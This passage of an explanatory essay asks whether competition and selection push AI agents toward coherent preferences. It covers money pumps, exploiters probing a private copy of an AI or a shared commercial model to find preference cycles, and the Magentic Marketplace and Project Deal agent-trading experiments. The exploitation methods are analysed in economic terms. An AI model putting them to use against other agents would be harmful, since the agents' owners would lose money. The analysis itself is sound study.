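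- It is able to change its own preferences.

The gym assistant could fail at any of these points. If it handles each offer in a new conversation, it never sees all three purchases together. Even if it does, $52 a year may not seem worth the trouble. Most current language models also can't retrain themselves. AI Impacts concludes that agents face a *coherence pressure*, an incentive to become more coherent, but that for all we know it acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

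Grace points out that humans still make the choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't think this settles the matter for AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer, and becoming more coherent may be easier for a machine. Humans may also have faced pressures toward incoherence, for example if hypocrisy is useful to social animals.

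An owner can correct a system that doesn't correct itself, but the owner may not be aiming for coherence. In another of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner declines to buy a red ball for $13, and on Tuesday the AI buys one for $15. The AI's preferences are consistent, because a ball on Tuesday is different from a ball on Wednesday, so it has no internal reason to change them. But the owner has a reason to change them, because they don't match the owner's own. If the owner's preferences were cyclic, a closer match could make the AI less coherent.

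But incoherence could also disappear without anyone correcting it, if incoherent designs lose out to others. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of simple machines that copy themselves and react to their surroundings with random reflexes. Some change their surroundings back and forth between states. Others have reflexes that lead steadily to a state in which they can make more copies, so they become more common. Once there are enough of these coherent machines, they can start to exploit the rest, which the post describes as pools of resources.

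A small repeated loss can matter a great deal in this kind of selection. Suppose two companies run trading agents that start with the same amount of money and earn the same returns, but one company's agents have a flaw that lets exploiters take 1% of their remaining money each round. After 100 rounds, that company has about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much money as its rival. Customers and investors could move to the rival without knowing what caused the difference.

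But selection depends on overall results. If the flawed agents also forecast better and earn an extra 2% each round, their wealth relative to the coherent agents' grows by a factor of 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 per round. After 100 rounds, they have about 2.7 times as much. Competition would then spread the flaw along with the better forecasts, at least until someone built an agent with the forecasts and without the flaw.

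Speed can also compensate for incoherence. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never makes a mistake with one that is 1% faster but has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps. The commenter adds that this changes once coherent agents can exploit the mistakes, but such agents would have to arise first.

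Selection among AI systems also differs from natural selection because people guide it. *The Selfish Machine* considers this the most important difference and compares it to breeding domestic animals. Breeders select for traits they can see. Similarly, if developers choose between designs by test scores, and no test measures losses to exploiters, a flaw that causes a 1% loss may persist for a long time. If a test does measure these losses, developers can remove the flaw in one update, without waiting for the companies that use the system to go bankrupt.

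Neither kind of selection has to produce coherent preferences, because there are easier ways to stop a money pump. An agent can keep a list of its trades and refuse to pay for anything it has recently given away. It can also hide its preferences, limit its spending, or deal only with sellers its owner has approved. The gym assistant could have kept its inconsistent preferences and still saved the dollar by comparing each new contract with its earlier ones. The step from "the survivors are hard to exploit" to "the survivors are coherent" therefore seems to be the weakest in the argument.

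### One dominant system or many

In a world with one dominant AI, hardly anyone would be able to pump it. Anyone who tried would have to find flaws in a system that understood trading better than they did. The AI would still have reasons to avoid waste like the taxi rides. Bales notes that an agent can lose in this way without an exploiter, but he thinks this justifies only a limited immunity, since chance events don't target an agent's flaws as an adversary would.

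Omohundro would reply that even an AI without rivals would examine itself for every possible vulnerability, though he adds that it would do so only if this didn't take too many resources. Such an AI would gain very little from removing flaws that only a rival could exploit. But it might already have become coherent if it had to compete with other systems before becoming dominant.

A dominant AI might also consist of many parts that share a budget. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, as in the vote by Alice, Bob and Carol. If one part keeps paying to move equipment to a new site and another keeps paying to move it back, the system loses money even though no outsider gains any.

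A *multipolar setting*, where several powerful AI systems trade, bargain or compete and none is in control, has more potential exploiters. *Agency and Coherence* argues that systems would face more pressure to become coherent among hostile agents than they do in ordinary training, where a model usually learns alone from data or tasks that aren't designed to exploit it. The post adds that enough ordinary training could also make a model coherent.

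A system with more rivals would also face more threats, lies and hard bargaining. It would have more to gain from every kind of defence, so developers would have to divide their attention between coherence and the others. The winners wouldn't have to be coherent either, since an exploiter needs to be consistent only about the trades it profits from. Competition among many systems makes exploitation more likely, but whether incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage depends on how the systems trade.

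### Visible code, shared flaws and fast trades

Bales mentions in a footnote that an adversary might gain access to an AI's source code, and leaves open how much this would change. Such access would make it easier to find out what the victim prefers, which is otherwise one of the main obstacles to a money pump. The exploiter could run a private copy of the AI, offer it thousands of trades, and approach the real one only after finding a cycle. The program that learned to beat KataGo at Go had similar access. If the victim is a language model, the exploiter may not need the code, because it can pay to use the same commercial model, though it would still have to guess the victim's instructions and records.

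If exploiters had to reveal their code too, the Upfront Money Pump would become more practical, because a victim that could read the trader's program would know the later offers were coming. But visible code would also protect some agents, because an exploiter that saw an agent's rule against buying back what it had sold would know not to waste time on it.

Many AI systems may share a flaw, because thousands of companies can use the same model. Suppose it costs $30 to find a cycle of trades that exploits an agent, and each agent loses only 10 cents before its spending limit stops the trades. Exploiting the agents isn't worthwhile if each has a different flaw, but if 1,000 agents have the same one, the exploiter spends $30 once and collects $100. A developer that discovers a shared flaw also has more reason to fix it and can protect all 1,000 agents with one update, so shared flaws are corrected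 faster.

The speed of trading mostly affects how much an agent loses before anyone intervenes. At one round a day, the flawed trading agents would take over three months to lose 63% of their money relative to their rivals. At one round a second, they would take less than two minutes, so a person who checked the account every evening would notice too late. But a simple program can react within a second. If it were set to stop all trading when the account had fallen by 10%, it would do so after 11 rounds, assuming the agents had no other gains or losses.

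Trading costs also limit how much an exploiter can take with a money pump. If an agent starts with $100 and loses 1% of its remaining money each round, it has less than $50 after 69 rounds. If each round costs the exploiter 50 cents, another round would then lose the exploiter money. With lower trading costs, the exploiter could profitably continue for more rounds.

More exploiters don't necessarily mean larger losses. If several traders know about the same cycle in an agent's preferences and swaps cost them nothing, they may undercut one another until the agent pays almost nothing, as in Laibson's model of human markets. The agent then keeps its money and stays inconsistent, and nobody has a reason to correct it. So the presence of many exploiters can be a reason to doubt that exploitation will cost AI systems much.

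This protection works only if the agent compares offers. If it accepts the first one, the exploiters will compete on speed instead of price, and the agent will pay the full price.

### AI agents that trade with each other

Language models seem to favor the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay.

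Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal usually cost $15, an agent that found it for $12 at a suitable restaurant scored 30 − 12 = 18. An agent that paid $10 at a restaurant without live music scored −10.

When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer lists.

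Bansal and colleagues found that every model had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received, so responding quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. They suspect this bias helps explain the harm from longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad proposal first. The extra messages also fill its working memory.

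This bias is the closest the experiment comes to incoherence. An agent that picks whichever of two offers comes first doesn't have a stable preference between them, and the scores gave it no reason to hurry. But the customers lost by missing better offers. They couldn't sell a meal back, so no business could lead them through a cycle of trades. A coherent agent that was bad at searching could have made the same purchases.

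Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents against each other in a market for real goods. The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then negotiated for them on the company's messaging system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

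Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. These differences may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better ones.

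One employee's lab-grown ruby shows how the difference arose. Opus asked for $60, attracted several buyers, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. If $35 was above the owner's minimum, the sale still left the owner better off by their own preferences, so it wasn't a money pump. A perfectly coherent agent that started too low and gave in too easily would have got the same price.

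Other mistakes came from poor information. The interviews lasted less than 10 minutes, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He might have wanted one such snowboard but not two, which is a consistent preference that his agent had no information about.

The weaker agents in Project Deal, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, may also have been the less coherent ones. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest transitivity score of the 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's investment tests, though those tests didn't include Opus 4.5. If so, the more coherent agents made more money, which fits the argument about competition but doesn't show that coherence was the reason. In the deals that Anthropic describes, the better negotiator came out ahead, and no agent traded its way back to what it started with. An experiment to isolate the effect of incoherence would need agents that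 bargain equally well but differ in consistency, and it would have to let them resell what they bought.

The experiment is more informative about whether people would correct a losing system. The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

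If people don't notice that their agent is getting prices more than 10% worse, they are unlikely to notice a 1% loss to a money pump. Anthropic could see the difference only because it had records of the same items selling under different agents. Companies that run agents for many customers could make similar comparisons, so any correction would probably have to come from them.
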